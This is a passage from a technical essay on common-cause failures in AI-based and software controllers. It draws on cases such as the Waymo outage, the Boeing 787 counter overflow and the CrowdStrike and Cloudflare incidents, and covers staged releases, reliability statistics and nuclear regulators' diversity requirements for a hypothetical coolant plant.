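On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that driverless Waymo taxis had stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

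Waymo confirmed three days later that its cars had added to the congestion. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage, which affected nearly a third of the city, caused a spike in requests and then a backlog, so some cars had to wait for an answer. Waymo paused the service, instructed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

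The problem was a rule shared by the whole fleet, not simply a trained model misreading a traffic light. Asking for confirmation was probably sensible for any one car, but one event triggered the rule across the city faster than Waymo could respond.

This kind of backlog builds with little warning. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute. An outage that raises requests from 20 to 50 a minute causes no lasting delay, but one that raises them to 90 adds 30 requests to the queue every minute, and after 20 minutes a new request has to wait ten minutes. Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller outages, but those were poor evidence of how it would perform in a large one.

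Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could require freeing particular cars first. That may be difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

Dividing the fleet by city would not have helped in San Francisco, because every car there would still have had the same rule. Separate support teams would keep a backlog in one city from delaying cars elsewhere, but they could not share capacity. If four cities each have a team that can answer 15 requests a minute, and requests in one city rise to 50 a minute, that city's queue grows by 35 a minute. If a joint team that can answer 60 a minute serves all four, and the other three cities each send five a minute, the queue grows by only five a minute, but cars in all four cities are delayed. A joint team with a minimum capacity reserved for each city may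 be the best compromise.

Running two software versions in San Francisco might have kept more cars moving if one version asked for confirmation less often, although stalled cars could still have blocked the others. Waymo chose instead to update the whole fleet with information about power outages, so that the cars cross dark signals more decisively. This addresses the cause of the backlog more directly than a second version would, but it also adds a shared input, and a false outage report could affect every car that receives it.

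### Mixed versions and their upkeep

The three nuclear regulators warn that AI systems installed at several reactor sites can still fail from a common cause. Mixing versions can reduce the number of plants that fail at once, but it doesn't reduce the average number that fail over time. If all 200 coolant plants run one network, and a heatwave that triggers its defect comes once in ten years, 200 vessels overheat at once. If two equally reliable networks run 100 plants each, and their defects don't overlap, there will be two such events in ten years on average, each affecting 100 vessels.

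The total is the same, so the owner gains only if harm grows faster than the number of vessels, for example because emergency services can't cope or nobody is left to supply the customers. If harm is proportional to the square of that number, two events of 100 do half as much harm as one of 200.

The owner should mix the versions within each region. If every plant in a heatwave's path runs the same network, the other version protects only plants the heatwave would have missed anyway. Dividing a fleet by region is more useful against faults that spread through the owner's systems, such as a server that sends out the wrong settings.

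A second version needs its own training, testing and repairs, and its monitor needs fresh tests after each change. Each version also gathers experience more slowly. With five bursts a year at each plant, the defect in the original network has a 67% chance of appearing within a year if all the plants run that network, but only 42% if half of them do. The 4,600 failure-free demands that support a claim of one failure in 1,000 take 4.6 years to collect with one version and 9.2 years with two. If the second version gets less attention and fails twice as often as the first, the fleet has 50% more failures than with the first version alone.

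For a fleet of 200 plants, a second version is probably worth its upkeep only if many simultaneous failures would do far more harm than the same number spread over several years. Otherwise the owner would do better to spend the money on one well-tested version, strict limits on its outputs and gradual release.

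## Staged activation: putting channels and fleets into service at different times

Engineers stage activation in two ways. They can start, restart or update the channels of one system at different times, so that a defect triggered by running time or internal state stops one channel at a time. They can also release a new controller to a few units of a fleet before the rest, so that a defect appears while few units are exposed. Both methods require someone to notice the first failure and act before the next.

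### The Boeing 787's generator controllers

Each engine-mounted generator on a Boeing 787 has its own control unit. In laboratory tests, Boeing found that a software counter in these units overflows after 248 days of continuous power and puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had started together, they would enter failsafe mode together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power in any phase of flight. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, warned in a directive that the crew could then lose control (Federal Register, 2015).

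The directive does not give the counter's format, but a signed 32-bit integer that counts hundredths of a second overflows after 248.6 days. The failsafe mode may be a sensible response when one generator controller has a problem and the other three are working, but it is dangerous when all four enter it at once.

The FAA waived the usual public comment period and told airlines to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, which took about an hour's work. If an airline missed one power-down, the next would be due at 240 days, eight days before the overflow. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required new software in all six of the aircraft's generator control units within 12 months, which ended the repeated power-downs.

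The power-downs kept every counter below its limit, but they did not stagger the units, because they restarted them all together. If the four main units had started at evenly spaced times, one would have dropped out about every 62 days, giving mechanics time to restart it before the next one failed. Regular resets are the better remedy for a known defect, because no unit fails. But engineers can choose a safe reset interval only if they know how long the defect takes to appear, whereas staggered starts also give some protection against counters that nobody has found.

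### When different starting times help

IEC 62340 (2007), an international standard on common-cause failure in nuclear control systems, provides the general idea behind staged activation. Its design rules call for independent systems either to follow different signal trajectories (histories of inputs and internal states) or to be insensitive to the conditions they share.

We can write a situation x as a pair (u, h), where u is what all the channels receive from outside, such as a burst of heat, and h is a channel's own history since it started, including its running time and stored data. Staggering changes only h. If, for some u, the defect set D contains (u, h) for every possible h, then all the channels fail when that u arrives, no matter when they started.

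Staggered starts do not protect against triggers that reach every channel at once, regardless of when each channel started. IEC lists input transients, environmental stress and calendar dates among the common triggers. Channels started on Monday and Friday, for example, still reach 29 February at the same moment. Staggered starts would not have prevented the UK flight-plan failure either, and they do not help with bursts of heat that the coolant network responds to incorrectly regardless of its history.

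Staggered restarts do help with defects that depend on both u and h. Suppose the coolant network misjudges a burst only after its internal memory has accumulated data for more than 60 days. If technicians restart each channel every 90 days, with the three restarts 30 days apart, only one channel at a time is past 60 days, and the other two outvote it.

The interval between starts must be longer than the time needed to notice and repair a failure plus any variation in when the failure occurs. If a memory leak stops a channel after 95 to 105 days, depending on its workload, channels that started three days apart could stop on the same day. With starts 30 days apart, at least 20 days separate the failures. A power cut that restarts all three channels removes the stagger, so technicians have to restart two of them again at different times to restore it.

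If a trained controller's network uses its recent history, its first commands after a restart may differ from those of the other channels, so it should stay out of the vote until it has rebuilt its memory. Copying the memory from a running channel is quicker, but it would also copy any corrupted state and remove the difference that the stagger created.

Engineers can also stagger tests. In the earlier lock-up example, testing all three channels together every 100 days leaves two or more stuck about 0.9% of the time. Testing one channel in turn every 33 days takes the same work and reduces this to about 0.6%.

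The IAEA applies the same principle to modifications and suggests procedures that forbid changing parameters in several channels at once. If one computer loads changes into several systems, it may communicate with only one at a time, and the design may require that system to be running normally before the computer connects to the next.

Updating the coolant plant's three channels one at a time creates a natural trial of the new network. While only one channel runs it, the median voter passes its command to the plant only when that command lies between the two old ones. But once technicians update the second channel, the new networks have a majority, so they go from a very cautious trial to almost full authority in one step.

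### From a trial without authority to the whole fleet

A fleet release needs smaller steps than that. The table gives a possible plan for the 200 coolant plants, with illustrative limits. The owner should set the actual limits before the release starts, when no one is yet under pressure to explain away a bad result.

| Stage | Plants | Authority of the new network | Entry condition | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
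| Without authority | 10 | None; a log records its commands | Passes the offline tests | It crashes, or commands too little flow in a burst |
| Limited authority | 10 | May cut the flow by up to 11% | Engineers have explained every large disagreement in the log | The vessel passes 140°C, or the monitor intervenes too often |
| A few units | 10 | Full, with monitor and fallback | Staff have rehearsed the rollback on a real plant | As above, or any trip without an explanation |
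| Wider release | 50, then 200 | Full, with monitor and fallback | The exposure target is met | As above, counted separately for each batch |

Rollback means returning to the previous version. Staff must keep that version and its settings, and be able to reinstall it even if the new network has crashed. The fallback runs the plant during the rollback.

Running a controller without authority, often called shadow mode, reveals crashes, memory leaks, missing inputs and wrong units at no risk to the vessel. It misses failures that the controller's own actions would cause, because another controller is running the plant that produces the readings.

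Suppose the new network commands one litre per second too little whenever the vessel is at its normal temperature. The log shows a small, steady difference between the two controllers' commands, because the old controller brings the vessel back to normal before each new reading. If the new network were in control, the same error would warm the vessel by about 1°C per control step until the network corrected it. If the temperature never strayed more than 5°C from normal in the training records, it would be outside the training range after six steps. The log contains no evidence of what the network would command at such temperatures.

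Engineers can start a simulation from a recorded state and let the new network control what follows. This closes the loop, but it reintroduces any defect in the simulator. Giving the network limited authority closes the loop in the real plant, although the conventional controllers still correct most of its mistakes. Each increase in authority can therefore expose new failures, and operating hours from an earlier stage are evidence only about failures that could have occurred in that stage.

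### How much operation reveals a defect

Suppose a defect causes one failure per 100,000 plant-hours on average, at random times and independently in each plant. With rate λ, N plants and t hours, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

P = 1 − e^(−λNt)

If a design defect causes an average of one failure per 100,000 plant-hours, running ten plants for 1,000 hours each gives only a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure. A 95% chance takes about 300,000 plant-hours, or 3.4 years at ten plants. If staff notice only half of the failures, the time doubles to 6.8 years.

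The overheating defect in the coolant network is about 16 times rarer, since each plant has only five bursts a year. A ten-plant trial would need about 54 years for a 95% chance of revealing it. Staged release can therefore catch fairly frequent defects, but for very rare ones it has the same limits as any other statistical test.

Owners can speed up a trial by choosing plants where the defect is more likely to appear. If it is ten times as frequent where the pumps are worn, ten such plants would need only about four months to reach the 95% chance of seeing it. A trial at the ten newest plants would probably be more convenient but much less informative.

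Releasing the network to all 200 plants would also reveal the defect sooner, in about two months instead of 3.4 years. The average number of failures up to and including the first one that staff notice is the same either way, at one if they notice every failure and two if they notice half. Staging reduces the number of further failures before the network is rolled back. If investigation and rollback take 500 hours, 200 plants have one further failure on average, while ten plants have 0.05.

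Staged activation helps more when one trigger reaches many plants at once. If a heatwave sets off a defect in every plant that runs the new network, a ten-plant stage limits the damage to ten vessels instead of 200. But if such a heatwave comes once in ten years on average, a 3.4-year trial has a 29% chance of including one, whether ten of these plants take part or all 200. For such triggers, the owner has to count calendar time rather than plant-hours.

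### Growing the fleet on past safe operation

When a stage ends without a failure, the owner must decide how large a next step that result justifies. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed confidence bootstrapping, a conservative method for autonomous vehicles. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the method links each deployment step to a lower bound on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period. The early steps keep the risk small, and safe operation raises the bound for later ones.

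A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let θ be the owner's prior probability that the network has no dangerous defect at all. If it has one, let x be the chance that it would nevertheless have survived the n plant-hours so far. The chance of surviving another m plant-hours is then

(θ + (1 − θ) x^(1 + m/n)) / (θ + (1 − θ) x)

The owner doesn't know x, so the cautious choice is the value of x that makes the result smallest. For θ = 90%, this gives the following lower bounds.

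| Length of the next period, in plant-hours | Chance of no failure is at least |
|---|---|
| One tenth of past operation | 99.6% |
| Equal to past operation | 97.4% |
| Ten times past operation | 92.7% |
| Twenty times past operation | 91.7% |

The bound depends on the ratio of future to past operation. If ten plants run for 1,000 hours without failure and the owner then releases the network to all 200 for another 1,000, the next stage contains twenty times as many plant-hours as the trial. The trial has raised the owner's confidence only from 90% to 91.7%. If each new stage instead adds only as many plant-hours as have already been accumulated, the figure is 97.4% for every stage that follows operation without failure.

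It is hard to justify 90% confidence that a neural network has no dangerous defect. If this prior confidence (θ) is only 50%, then after a period of failure-free operation, the lower bound on the probability of another equally long failure-free period falls to 83%. The calculation also assumes that future operation will resemble past operation, so a winter without failures is weak evidence against a defect that appears only at summer coolant temperatures.

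It also assumes that a defective network's failures occur independently, which may be wrong. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that successive test results are independent. For a reactor protection system that may be free of faults, every failure-free test still increases confidence, but only up to a ceiling below 100%. If the assessor rules out fault-free software, a very long run of failure-free tests can eventually reduce confidence, because a system with strongly correlated results could also produce it.

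### Stopping rules and a staged release on the road

When accidents are rare, monitor interventions are a better basis for stopping a release because they happen more often. Suppose the old network causes two interventions per 1,000 plant-hours, or about 20 in a trial of 10,000 plant-hours. If the owner stops the release at 32 interventions, a new network that is equally good has less than a 1% chance of being stopped, while one that causes twice as many interventions has about a 91% chance. This rule works only for failures that the monitor can detect.

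*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives a threshold for a safeguard that has to disengage an aircraft's trained perception system when the aircraft deviates too far from its intended position while taxiing. At most two failed disengagements in at least ten taxi operations would confirm the safeguard's performance. This is weak evidence, because a safeguard that fails 40% of the time has about a 17% chance of passing with ten attempts.

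The paper gives more useful advice on changes. If operators later allow a larger deviation before disengagement, they should keep counting failures against the original limit. Otherwise the figures would not show a gradual loosening of the safeguard, and a stopping rule based on them would never take effect.

Tesla stopped a staged release of version 10.3 of its driver-assistance software in October 2021. According to the company's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, Tesla sent the update on 23 October to cars in a limited early-access programme. By the next morning, customers were reporting false collision warnings and unexpected automatic braking, which Tesla traced to a communication error between two chips. It cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it and returned others to the earlier version. By 29 October, nearly all of the 11,704 affected cars had a corrected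 version, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The early-access group was a small part of Tesla's fleet, so releasing the update to it first limited how many cars had the defect. But the update reached thousands of cars almost at once, and a first batch of a few hundred would probably have revealed the problem just as quickly. The defect was also easy to notice, because drivers feel it when a car brakes for no reason. If the network had instead failed to recognise an unusual kind of lorry, drivers would have had nothing to report until a car met one.

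### Files that reach every unit at once

Some companies stage their software releases but not the data files that the software reads. CrowdStrike, a computer security company, sent such a file to Windows machines around the world on 19 July 2024. According to the company's root-cause analysis, part of its software defined 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch went unnoticed for months because earlier files didn't need a 21st value. The new file did, so the software read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

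CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines had already crashed and could not start properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. Customers had been able to delay new versions of the program but not these files, which CrowdStrike has since begun to release in stages. Staging the files leaves some machines unprotected against new attacks for longer, whereas settings for a coolant network can usually wait.

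The failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was closer to the case of a learned controller because the faulty file listed the input features for a trained model that estimates whether a visitor is a bot. Cloudflare's report says that on 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions made the query that builds this file return duplicate rows. The file doubled in size and exceeded the 200-feature limit in the software that handles traffic, which then crashed across the network. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later.

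Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, but it sent the file built from that database to its whole network every few minutes. The gradual change therefore gave no protection, and it made the diagnosis harder. Good and bad files alternated, depending on which part of the database had built them, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed, and engineers at first suspected an attack. To protect a fleet, engineers have to stage the release of the final file to the units, even if they have already staged the changes that produced it.

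An older version of Cloudflare's traffic software received the same file and did not crash, but it scored every visitor as a bot, so customers who blocked bots also blocked genuine visitors. One bad file caused loss of function in one version and spurious operation in the other.

A small first batch can also miss defects that appear only when several updated units interact. In December 1989, AT&T loaded new software into all 114 of its US long-distance telephone switches. A month later, one switch in New York reset itself and resumed sending calls. When two of its messages reached a neighbouring switch in quick succession, that switch reset too, and the same sequence spread through the network for nine hours. Engineers ended the outage by reloading the old version. A trial on a single switch would probably have missed the defect, because the updated switches triggered it in one another. For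 controllers that exchange data, an early stage should include a group of connected units.

### What retraining does to earlier evidence

Retraining changes a network's behaviour, so the owner can count the hours the old version ran in a staged release towards the new version only with an argument that connects the two. Suppose the owner is 99% sure that the old network meets the safety target and 90% sure that the retrained one is no worse. The owner can then be at least 89% sure that the retrained network meets the target. Even unlimited experience with the old network would raise this lower bound only to 90%.

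*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a similar premise for autonomous vehicles, that version B is safer than version A with some probability. Fatality-free miles with version A then reduce the number that version B has to drive. If the belief in the improvement is strong enough, version A's miles can support the claim for version B without any test miles on B. This is mathematically correct but risky in practice, because the conclusion then depends on a judgement about a version that nobody has operated.

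*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that moves to an area where adverse conditions occur in 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, confidence in the required safety level is 0.844 if the assessor ignores the old area. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it to about 0.899. More of these would hardly help, because the assumptions limit how much they can raise confidence.

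The premise of "no worse" is especially doubtful for retrained networks. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network, and the new version failed on some cases that its predecessor had handled correctly. An owner could look for such cases by replaying the inputs from earlier stages through the new network, but replay has the same blind spot as shadow mode. Once engineers add those inputs to the training data, good results on them are also no longer independent evidence.

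Frequent retraining can prevent evidence from accumulating. If the owner replaces the network every month, ten trial plants give each version about 7,300 plant-hours. A defect that causes one failure per 100,000 plant-hours then has only a 7% chance of appearing before the next version arrives. Networks that continue to learn in service make this worse, because each plant soon has its own version and experience at one plant is weaker evidence about the others. A staged release can support a claim about the fleet only if the owner freezes the network during the release and restarts the count of plant-hours after every retraining, with at most limited credit for earlier hours.

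## Judging whether the defence is adequate

Diverse networks, monitors, segments and staged releases all reduce the risk of a common-cause failure, but someone has to judge whether they are enough together. In US nuclear regulation, the applicant makes the case in a defence-in-depth-and-diversity assessment, which examines whether the plant would stay safe if a common-cause failure occurred. NRC staff review the assessment using Branch Technical Position 7-19, whose Revision 9 replaced the 2021 version in May 2024.

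The document guides reviewers and does not bind applicants, who may use another method if they explain how it satisfies the regulations. Its status may also change, because a presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale within 18 months. Applicants should therefore check which revision applies when they file.

### What the applicant has to show

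The NRC's commissioners set the underlying policy in 2023, in four points. The applicant must:

1. assess the whole facility with the new digital system in it, in as much depth as the system's risk warrants
2. analyse each postulated common-cause failure with realistic assumptions, a risk calculation or both
3. show that each failure is reasonably prevented, mitigated or too small a risk to matter
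4. give operators independent displays and controls for starting the critical safety functions by hand, or propose something equally safe

The NRC lets applicants analyse common-cause failures using realistic assumptions, such as normal temperatures and flows instead of the worst permitted ones. It does so because it treats these failures as less likely than the accidents a plant must be designed for. That premise is doubtful for a learned controller, since the original coolant network would fail about once a year across the 200 plants.

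The depth of the review depends on what the system does. A system that shuts down the reactor always needs a detailed assessment. The chiller that cools the control room needs a less detailed one, because staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the plant down. For the least important equipment, a short failure analysis is enough if a failure can't disable a safety function and the equipment isn't connected to anything more important. A neural network that suggests maintenance dates might qualify, but one that sets the coolant flow would not.

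The analyst then divides the system into blocks, which are pieces of equipment or software whose failures should not spread to other blocks. If several functions use the same block, one defect can disable them all. Reviewers may assume that blocks of a different design keep working, but this is risky for trained networks. Three networks trained in one faulty simulator look like three different blocks because the simulator never appears on a diagram of the installed system, so the analyst has to add it from the inventory of shared ingredients.

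NRC reviewers consider not only total failures but also postulated failures in which a system completes only part of its action and gives false indications. Operators may take longer to correct these than a complete failure. In the coolant plant, for example, six of the 12 pumps might start while the display shows all of them running.

### Ruling a failure out

An applicant can avoid analysing the consequences of a common-cause failure by showing that the failure needs no further consideration. For important systems, the NRC accepts diversity within the system, testing or another method with a sound technical basis. For less important systems, it also accepts a qualitative argument based on the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience.

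The testing criteria require testers to try every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every executable path through the logic and every transition between operating modes, and to check all the outputs each time. A learned controller with ten inputs, each with 1,000 levels, has 10³⁰ input combinations. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 32 trillion years. If the controller's output depends on its last ten sets of readings, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences.

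A very small network could pass a test of every possible input. If it has no memory and two inputs of 1,000 levels each, there are a million combinations, which would take about 28 hours to test at ten a second. But the testers would need to know the correct output for each combination, and an engineer with a complete table of those outputs could install the table instead of the network.

Diversity is a more realistic approach, but the criteria require more than different designs. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts may not share a power supply, memory or communication module whose failure could defeat the function, or engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect all of them.

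The rule on tools is hard to meet because most teams train their networks with one of a few software libraries. An applicant could argue that some shared tools are less dangerous than others. If a library calculates the training corrections wrongly, the networks will probably perform badly in tests and somebody will notice. An error in a simulator can go unnoticed if the same simulator is also used for the tests. The criterion makes no such distinction, so an applicant who shares a training library would probably have to justify it as an alternative approach. Garcia also wants the analysis to cover the contribution of software tools, but does not ban shared ones.

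The NRC gives a watchdog timer as an example of another acceptable method. The timer puts equipment into a safe state when a controller stops responding, and it must not depend on the controller's software. It would catch a coolant network that crashes but not one that keeps commanding the wrong flow. A suitable fixed limit on the network's output would protect against both failures.

### Coping with a failure that remains

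If the applicant can't rule out a failure, a diverse means can mitigate it by performing the same function or a different one. The means can be an existing system, a new one or an operator's action. It need not meet the standards for safety equipment, but it must be good enough to work in accident conditions. The applicant must also show that the same defect is unlikely to disable it.

A simple backup for a learned controller, such as a hard-wired temperature switch, fits these criteria well because it shares no training data, simulator or compiler with the network. The applicant still has to check how the switch connects to the plant. If it sends its command through the network's output card, a failed card stops both. If the switch and the network can both command the pumps, the switch must have priority.

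The applicant may also show that the consequences are acceptable without any backup. For a disturbance that operators expect during the plant's life, radiation releases must stay within 10% of the dose guideline and the reactor's coolant boundary must hold. For a rarer accident, releases must stay within the full guideline, and the coolant boundary and the containment must hold.

Manual controls have to pass similar checks. They should connect to the equipment downstream of anything the defect could affect, and the applicant must show that operators can perform the action reliably in the time available. The same controls can serve as the diverse means for a particular failure only if operators have enough time to respond to it.

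### Diversity attributes

Two reports for the NRC help applicants describe how systems differ. NUREG/CR-6303 (1994) lists six kinds of diversity. The table applies them to the three coolant networks from different teams.

| Attribute | What differs | Coolant networks |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The technology or basic approach | Same: all are neural networks |
| Equipment | The make or type of hardware | Different processors |
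| Function | The physical action or purpose | Same: all set the coolant flow |
| Human | The people who design and test | Different teams |
| Signal | The quantities measured | Same quantities, and one shared flow meter |
| Software | The algorithms and program logic | Different architectures and compilers |

NUREG/CR-7007 (2010) rearranges these into seven attributes. It separates the equipment manufacturer from the type of processing hardware, and widens the human attribute to cover the whole life cycle. It also proposes strategies that combine attributes, and a way to score them.

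The NRC warns against using the score as the only justification because nobody has benchmarked the method, so a higher score has not been shown to mean a lower joint failure rate. The score could mislead in the case of the coolant networks, which differ in three of the six attributes but all start the pumps too late because they learned from the same simulator. Neither list has a separate heading for training data, simulators or rewards. An assessor could consider these under the human or life-cycle attribute, but if points are added up, those for a different processor could still offset a shared simulator, even though changing the processor does not correct the pump timing.

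The attributes are more useful when the assessor uses them to ask about a particular defect. For the late pump start, the assessor would ask which attribute makes at least one channel respond in time. A hard-wired switch set from measurements of the real pumps differs from the other channels in a way that would let it do so.

### Can anyone calculate a network's failure probability?

In September 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators stated that no method can quantify an AI component's failure probability, and concluded that confidence may have to come from the architecture around the component. They also considered that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance about most AI systems. Their paper sets out principles and is neither a requirement nor formal guidance.

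The regulators sort AI systems by the consequences of failure and by how independently the system acts. They are most concerned about systems whose failure could significantly affect safety and whose outputs people may not have time to check. Control and protection algorithms are in this group, and the coolant network would be too. Such a system must either work properly or have more robust equipment to mitigate its failure. The regulators add that in some applications the consequences could be so severe that using AI would be very hard to justify.

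Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory published a reliability analysis for machine learning in control systems in the same month. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, present a method called DARE, which scores each prediction by its similarity to the training data:

r = Q × average of K over the N nearby training points

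Q is the model's performance on its training data. K is 1 if the new case, including the model's prediction, exactly matches a training point, and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The user chooses an interpolation length for each variable, and K drops to 0.2 at half that length. If only temperature differs, the interpolation length is 20°C, and three training points are 2, 4 and 10°C away, the values of K are 0.73, 0.53 and 0.20. With Q = 1, r is 0.48, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would reject the prediction and use a fallback.

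The team tested DARE on a network that estimates the peak fuel temperature in a simulated reactor when one of its two coolant pumps slows down. The network learned from 125 simulated events. Each of the three test sets had 255 events and 510,000 predictions. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10°C of the simulated temperature.

On events similar to the training data, DARE rejected all of the roughly 80,000 wrong predictions, along with 10.8% of the correct ones. On hotter events, it rejected 68.4% of all predictions. The report treats all of these rejected predictions as correct, but another of its tables lists 108,590 wrong predictions for the hotter events. If DARE rejected all of those, it also rejected about 60% of the correct ones.

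These are good results for a filter, but r is not a failure probability. On the first test set, DARE accepted 383,643 predictions with scores of 0.5 or more, and none was wrong. If a score of 0.6 meant a 60% chance of being right, many of these predictions would have been wrong. The filter can also let errors through. When the team tuned the interpolation lengths to minimise errors on the training data, about 500 wrong predictions passed on the first test set.

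Shorthill and colleagues also derive a formula for reliability over many demands but advise using it cautiously. With perfect training performance and an average K of 0.95, it gives the network a 0.7% chance of handling 100 demands without failure. The formula makes reliability fall with use, although software does not wear out. Their alternative multiplies Q by the average K, giving 95% however often the network runs.

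Either result depends on the closed-world assumption that the training data are valid for the network's operating conditions, which is false in the coolant plant. A fast burst closely resembles the simulated bursts the networks learned from, so DARE could give their late pump start a high score. The method also applies only to models without memory, and the experiment tested a temperature estimate, not a controller whose commands affect its next readings. DARE could help a monitor decide when to switch to a fallback, but it doesn't resolve the regulators' objection.

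The regulators' statement is too sweeping if it includes statistical testing. Failure-free tests can support modest claims about a network that no longer changes, such as one failure in 50 demands or perhaps one in 1,000. Testing cannot demonstrate much lower failure rates, and after retraining, the count of failure-free tests must largely start again.

### The IAEA, cars and aircraft

In September 2025 the IAEA published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, which covers risk assessment and graded approaches, among other subjects. The IAEA presents the recommendations as expert opinion, not a consensus of its member states, and any use of AI must stay within its existing safety standards. The publication's typical examples are condition monitoring, fault diagnosis and maintenance planning. A plant owner therefore can't treat it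 as approval for a learned protection channel.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 lets designers divide a demanding safety requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to a lower integrity level, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same software do not normally qualify. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. A carmaker using two differently trained networks would still need to analyse what they share before claiming the lower integrity levels.

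European aviation guidance has been stricter. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advised against any reduction of assurance levels for items inside an AI-based subsystem, and planned to revisit this limit as it gained experience. For now, these subsystems would not get the credit that conventional aircraft systems can get for a monitor with a high assurance level. This limit seems reasonable for two networks, whose independence is hard to show, but less so for a network with a simple conventional monitor.

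### Requiring diversity or calculating risk

The NRC's policy dates from 1993. In 2022 its staff asked the commissioners to allow risk-informed approaches as well, including the option of not installing a diverse automatic system. The commissioners agreed the following year, with some changes.

Supporters of a firm diversity requirement can point out that nobody can reliably predict how often a hidden design defect will cause a failure. The NRC acknowledges that traditional design analysis can't do this, and that some plant risk models leave out the details of digital systems and the connections between them. The calculated risk may therefore be low because the model omits a dangerous connection. A diverse backup can help even if nobody has identified the defect. Garcia calls diversity the primary means of dealing with systematic faults where prevention or mitigation is necessary.

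The argument for risk-based alternatives is that a second system adds expense and complexity even where the failure it covers would do little harm, and that other measures may work better. Garcia accepts both approaches and notes that the best solution may lie outside the control system, for example in a reactor whose physical design makes it safe.

The NRC's risk-informed method is useful for learned controllers because it can work without their failure probability. The analyst assumes that the common-cause failure will occur and calculates how much the plant's risk rises. If the frequency of core damage rises by less than one in a million per year, and that of large early releases by less than one in ten million per year, the failure is not risk significant and ordinary design and verification processes are enough.

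Applicants may also assume a probability below 1 if they can justify it, but this weakens the method for a trained network. Justifying a claim that three networks fail together once in 10,000 demands requires estimating joint failures, with all the same difficulties. The analyst must also model the worst commands the network could send, since a network that opens a valve at the wrong moment may be more dangerous than one that stops.

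The two sides disagree less than it seems. If a failure is risk significant and the applicant can't show that other measures are adequate, the NRC still requires a diverse means. For a learned controller, it makes sense to start by assuming that the controller will fail. If the plant would still be safe enough, a second network adds little; otherwise, a simple backup is easier to justify than another network.

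### The coolant plant's assessment

Suppose the owner wants the three networks from different teams to control all 12 pumps by a two-of-three vote. A hard-wired fallback with its own thermometers starts every pump when they read 129°C. Operators have a separate temperature display and a start button wired directly to the pumps. The NRC has no authority over this plant, but the owner can follow the same steps.

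| Question | Evidence | Gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system need a detailed assessment? | Too little flow in a burst overheats the vessel | None | Yes |
| Does diversity rule out a joint failure? | Different teams, architectures and processors | One simulator, flow meter and maintenance laptop | No |
| Does testing rule it out? | 1,000 simulated demands | Same faulty simulator; far too few combinations | No |
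| Can operators prevent overheating? | Separate display and start button | Too little time in a fast burst | Only in slow bursts |
| Can the fallback prevent it? | 4,600 failure-free tests | Few tests on bursts that the networks get wrong | Usually, but not often enough |
| Is unneeded full flow safe? | None | No calculation of stress in the vessel when the coolant is very cold | Unknown |

Worn pumps start slowly, so in the fastest burst the operators must start them before the vessel reaches 132°C. That leaves 3.5 seconds from a normal temperature of 125°C. The button is still worth having for slower bursts, but the owner can't rely on it as the main backup.

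The fallback's tests support a claim that it fails on at most one burst in 1,000. If the networks fail on every burst, a plant with five bursts a year will overheat its vessel as often as once every 200 years. If the owner's limit is once every 10,000 years, the design misses it by a factor of 50.

To meet the limit with this fallback, the owner would have to show that the networks fail together on no more than one burst in 50. Testing 228 representative bursts without a failure would support that with 99% confidence. But the faulty simulator can't supply them, and ten trial plants would need about four and a half years. The trial would also expose those plants to a risk that the owner has not yet shown to be acceptable. The calculation would hold only if the fallback worked as reliably on the bursts where the networks fail as on all the others, and fast bursts with worn pumps may be hard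 for both the networks and the fallback.

The owner should therefore refuse to give the networks full authority for now. Correcting the simulator, retraining the networks and adding a second flow meter would all help, but a second simple backup, triggered by pressure, would probably help more. If an assessor accepted a joint failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per burst for the two backups, the plant would just meet the limit even if the networks always failed. However, this figure is only twice the lowest common-cause probability that UK nuclear assessors recommend claiming, so the two backups would need very good evidence of their own.

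The owner can approve a more modest design now. Simple conventional controllers would run the pumps, and one network could only reduce their flow, by at most 11%. That limit already allows for the loss of one segment of three pumps, so under the risk-informed method the network's failure adds no risk of overheating as long as the other nine pumps work.

Approval should depend on four conditions:

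- A separate hard-wired device enforces the 11% limit, and the maintenance laptop can't change it.
- The same device removes the network's authority as soon as any pump stops or goes out for repair. With one segment lost and another pump missing, the plant needs the full flow of the remaining eight.
- The owner assesses the conventional controllers for a shared defect. If they are hard-wired, have no memory and use only two temperature readings, testers can cover all million combinations.
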